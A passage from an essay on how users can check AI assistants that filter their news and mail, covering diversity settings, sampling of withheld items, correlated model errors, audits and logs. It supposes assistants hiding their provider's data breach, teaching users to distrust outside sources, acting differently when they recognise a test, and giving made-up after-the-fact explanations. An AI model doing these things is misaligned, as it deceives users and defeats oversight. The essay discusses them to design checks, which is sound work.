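How the assistant tries to influence Ana also matters. Helberger and colleagues use a classification that separates open from hidden influence, and appeals to reflection from appeals to habit. A note that nine of her last ten stories about the bus came from one paper is open and makes her think. Putting an opposing article first works mostly through habit, since people tend to pick the top item, but Helberger and colleagues accept it if she can see what the assistant is doing. They rule out hidden manipulation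 even for a good cause. Open influence can still work. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that the bot broadened the range of arguments even when people knew it was AI.

### Defaults, user-set targets and public rules

A default reaches the most people because few ever change their settings. An assistant could show Ana one clearly labelled story a day from outside her habits unless she turns this off. Helberger and colleagues are wary of defaults because people accept them without thinking, which is also why defaults work. They suggest letting users reset a default, choose between ranking methods, and complain. They also suggest asking users at long intervals to review their choices. The provider would still decide what counts as outside Ana's habits, and could fill the daily slot with a partner's articles.

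Letting users set their own diversity targets fits best with the assistant's loyalty to them. Ana could ask for two stories in ten from papers she doesn't normally read, or for both sides of any council vote, and a distance measure would show how closely the assistant complied. Studies cited by Helberger and colleagues suggest that people like being able to tune recommendations. But Lazar and colleagues note that only a small minority typically use such controls, and those who do may already read widely. Users who want no opposing views can also set the target to zero.

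Public rules could reach people who never open the settings, and television provides a precedent. When Helberger and colleagues wrote, European law allowed governments to regulate on-screen programme guides, partly so that viewers could easily find public broadcasters. A similar rule for assistants could reserve a place for public service news in every briefing. This might do some good in a country with an independent broadcaster, but it would put state media into everyone's briefing where the government controls the broadcaster.

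A safer rule would require every assistant to offer a diversity setting and to explain the setting's default in plain words, without prescribing any content. The evidence doesn't yet justify a stricter rule, since the best experiment found small effects on polarisation and none on knowledge.

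## Whether users can check an assistant that filters everything

A diversity setting helps only if the assistant follows it. Ana, the tenant in the earlier examples, could ask for two stories in ten from unfamiliar papers and check by counting them as they arrive. But she can't see which stories her assistant withholds, and in a fully filtered environment she may have no other way to learn about them.

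### The argument from full dependence

Some people fear that relying on an assistant for everything differs in kind from relying on it for most things. The argument runs as follows:

1. To judge a filter, a user needs evidence about what it withheld.
2. In a fully filtered environment, that evidence also has to pass through the filter.
3. Evidence that a filter controls can't show whether the filter is reliable.
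4. So a user in a fully filtered environment can't judge whether her filter is reliable.

Someone who gets 90% of her information from an assistant can check that information against the other 10%. On this argument, giving up the last 10% harms her far more than giving up any earlier part, because she then has nothing left to check against.

Users need evidence about what an assistant withholds, because even reliable sources can leave a lot out. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen imagines getting all his news from intelligent, trustworthy professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every new opera but might miss that his country was sliding into fascism, even though nobody had told him anything false.

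People often deal with this by treating silence as evidence that nothing has happened. Ana may think that if the council were nearly bankrupt, she would have heard. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) builds on work by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg to explain when such reasoning is sound. Among other things, the source must reliably cover the subject and have had time to report on it. Ana's reasoning therefore assumes that her assistant covers the council well, so she can't use its silence as evidence that it does.

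All reports pass through the filter, but users can still observe events for themselves. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the example of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only experts can predict it, but anyone there on the day can see whether they were right. Similarly, when the number 14 bus fails to turn up in June, Ana will know that her assistant should have told her. But by then it will be too late to object, and many omissions have no visible result. If her old colleague's email never reaches her, she will probably assume that the colleague never wrote.

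Users can sometimes detect a bad filter from the information it lets through. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ask language models to judge pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a checker can see this without doing any arithmetic. But this check misses a model that accepts only the false claim, because its answers are consistent. Ana might likewise catch her assistant giving inconsistent reasons for dropping two stories, but she couldn't detect a steady bias this way.

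Reassurance from the assistant is even less useful. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show that a second person's agreement with a claim adds no evidence for it if he would be equally likely to agree whether the claim was true or false. An assistant that has misjudged a story is about as likely to say "I left out nothing important" as one that has judged every story correctly.

The argument therefore mostly holds when the assistant filters everything. But even one narrow channel outside the assistant gives the user some independent evidence, and all the practical remedies depend on having such a channel.

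### Is this different from trusting a doctor?

People already depend on experts they can't assess directly. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that help people choose between experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and past results. A patient who doubts her doctor can get most of this evidence from someone else. In a fully filtered environment, a user's assistant would deliver all five kinds of evidence about itself.

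She could still gather some of it before she starts, such as who pays the provider. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader can use that information without medical training.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that it is rational to defer to an AI system only if the system has proved reliable and is open about its limits. By this standard, Ana could reasonably distrust even an excellent assistant if she had no way to check it.

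Nguyen also distinguishes "epistemic bubbles", which omit outside voices, from "echo chambers", which teach their members to distrust those voices. Bubbles are fragile. If Ana's assistant only hides Saturday's demonstration, she can still learn about it from a poster in the street. But people also ask chatbots which news sources to believe. If the assistant has told Ana for years that posters and local papers exaggerate, she may see the poster and dismiss it. The assistant could also warn her that critics will accuse it of hiding things, and when they do, the correct prediction may make her trust it more.

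### Reading a random sample

The most direct check is to open some of the withheld items at random. If a share r of them are mistakes, the chance that n checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 / r.

| Share of withheld items that are mistakes | Checks needed | Time at ten checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10 months |
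| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 8 years |

Ana's assistant withholds 230 of her 240 daily items. If she checks 300 withheld items and finds no mistakes, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. But at a rate just below 1%, she would still miss about two items a day that she should have seen.

Random checks are very unlikely to catch a single deliberate omission. Suppose the assistant makes no mistakes but hides one report about its provider's data breach. It withholds about 84,000 items a year, so if Ana checked ten at random each day, she would have only a 4% chance of finding the report within the year. Sampling estimates how often a filter goes wrong, and one item in 84,000 hardly changes that rate, however important the item is. Ana would do better to search the withheld items for the provider's name and read every result, but she would need to know what to look for.

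An omission that affects many people is much easier to find than one aimed at Ana alone, because any of them might discover it. Suppose every assistant in Ana's town withholds the news of Saturday's demonstration, and 10,000 residents each check, at random, ten of the 230 items withheld from them that day. About 435 of them would find it. To tell the others, they would need a way to reach them that didn't go through the same assistants.

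Something other than the assistant also has to store the withheld items and draw the sample, or the assistant could leave the report out of both. Even then, sampling can't find everything. Ana's assistant showed her the landlord's letter, so the missing paragraph on contesting the rent isn't among the withheld items. Neither are articles the assistant never fetched.

### Asking a second assistant

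A second assistant could read the same mail and news and flag anything important that the first one dropped. It would have to read the originals, since the first assistant's briefing contains no trace of what is missing. How much this helps depends on how often both make the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for two models accepting the same false claim, which works equally well for two assistants missing the same important item:

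both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of important items that each assistant misses, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose one misses 10% and the other 5%:

| Correlation between mistakes | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5.0% |

At the highest correlation, the first assistant catches nothing that the second one misses.

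The middle two correlations come from tests by Gorbett and colleagues on 15 open-weight models, using software that infers a model's judgement from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet shared mistakes were only slightly less common in pairs from different families, where both models accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% in pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the models, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Shared mistakes also depend on each model's own error rate, so Ana may gain more from a more accurate second assistant than from a more different one.

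Models often make the same mistakes, and more accurate models tend to share more of them, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this by comparing 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random.

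Adding a third or a ninth assistant helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. If k judges have an average correlation c between their errors, they are worth roughly this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. However, an answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, which may not be a mistake when the sentence is ambiguous.

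In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 5.2% of maths problems. That is only 17 problems, and some of the failures may reflect faulty answer keys or marking rather than a shared weakness.

None of these experiments tested which messages or stories an assistant would withhold. Two personal assistants could share even more mistakes if both learned from the same history, such as one in which Ana never opens stories about council finance.

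A second assistant should be more useful against disloyalty. If one provider hides news of its own data breach, a competitor has no reason to hide it too. This protection fails when both providers obey the same government's content rules. Otherwise, Ana can ignore the items the assistants agree on and read the few they disagree on.

### Keeping some channels unfiltered

A local radio bulletin may be a better check on news than any of this, because its editors already select what they think matters. Suppose the bulletin has an independent 50% chance of covering each important local story that Ana's assistant misses. After five such omissions, there is a 97% chance that she has heard about at least one of them on the radio. Ten random checks a day could take years to uncover as much.

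The radio won't mention an email from Ana's colleague, so to check on private messages she needs to open the raw inbox now and then. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes "knowledge sanctuaries", human-vetted collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that libraries and universities would maintain. These would help Ana check a historical claim but not find out what her council did on Tuesday.

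### Audits and logs

Independent auditors can do far more checks than one person. If 1,000 volunteers each opened ten of their own withheld items a day and reported the mistakes, they would complete in three days the 30,000 checks that would take Ana eight years. Nobody else would have to read their mail.

A single audit soon goes out of date. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts, who concluded that one-time certification isn't enough for AI agents. Providers update agents after the test, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. The results also have to reach users without passing through the assistant. For example, an auditor could post each user a letter on the first of every month, so that the user would notice if one didn't come.

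A log of withheld items would let Ana and auditors examine individual decisions, but an entry that reads only "not relevant" would be useless. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that a record of a decision should state what would have changed it, in a form that others can test. A better entry would be: "Left out because you don't follow council finance. I would have included it if it affected a service you use." Ana uses the number 14, so she could see that the assistant had broken its own rule. An auditor could also change a detail in the story and check whether the assistant's new decision matched the log entry. Such tests are needed because a model's explanation may be plausible but made up after the decision.

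Even honest log entries can hide a pattern. Lumbroso describes how judges in Virginia departed from the same risk scores in ways that differed by race, which became visible only when researchers analysed many sentences together. Ana's log might give a good reason for every dropped story even if nearly all of those stories criticised one party.

The mail service should keep its own count of incoming messages, so that an entry missing from the log shows up as a mismatch. But a full log is also a record of everything anyone has sent Ana. Jenkins and colleagues warn that records kept for accountability can become surveillance, and that another company may hold the records an investigator needs. With 230 new entries a day, Ana would also be tempted to have her assistant summarise the log.

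### How often people check AI answers

These remedies protect people only if somebody uses them. Survey estimates of how often people verify AI output vary widely. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of respondents said they cross-checked it against outside sources. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than a third of users verified AI content and another in which 66% of employees relied on it without checking. The wording of the questions probably explains some of the gap, since someone who checks once a month can truthfully say they check.

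Records of behaviour suggest that users check sources less often than the highest figure implies. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which participants hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked about 12%, the highest rates for any system tested. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. The click rate is consistent with the low click-through rates for AI news answers. In a workplace survey, *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), 52% said they never or rarely clicked the sources.

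People differ widely in how often they check AI answers. In a six-question experiment, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that 82 participants consulted outside sources for every question and 63 for none, which suggests that checking is largely a personal habit. The stakes also matter. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) thought it especially important to be able to evaluate medical and legal answers. But checking uses up some of the time that AI saves. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

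People who do check may be using a less independent source than they think. In *Alignment Debt*, 64.5% of those who verified AI output mainly used Google, which now often puts an AI answer above its links. Someone who reads only that answer is checking AI output against more AI output.

All these studies concern answers that people could see. None measured how often users look for what an assistant left out. They probably do this less often than they check visible answers, since an omission gives them nothing to click. Even visible bias is easy to miss. In the book experiment described earlier, most people didn't notice that a chatbot was promoting certain books, although they could read everything it wrote.

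### Does relying on an assistant weaken judgement?

People who stop judging sources for themselves may get worse at it. Marchal and colleagues call this "cognitive deskilling" and cite two earlier studies as grounds for concern, but add no measurements. They note that the effect may take years to appear and that the technology changes too fast for long studies to stay relevant. The evidence that this skill declines with reliance on AI is therefore weak. The low checking rates don't establish a decline either, because people who no longer check sources may still know how. An assistant could also improve its users' judgement, for example by asking what they make of a source before giving its own view.

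A convincing test would randomly assign people to use an assistant heavily or lightly for a year or more, then have both groups judge unfamiliar sources without help. The result would also matter for sampling, because Ana has to recognise a wrongly withheld item when she opens it. If she recognised only half of them, she would need 600 checks instead of 300 to detect a 1% error rate. If she came to share her assistant's view of what is worth reading, she might open the story about the council's finances and agree that the assistant was right to withhold it.
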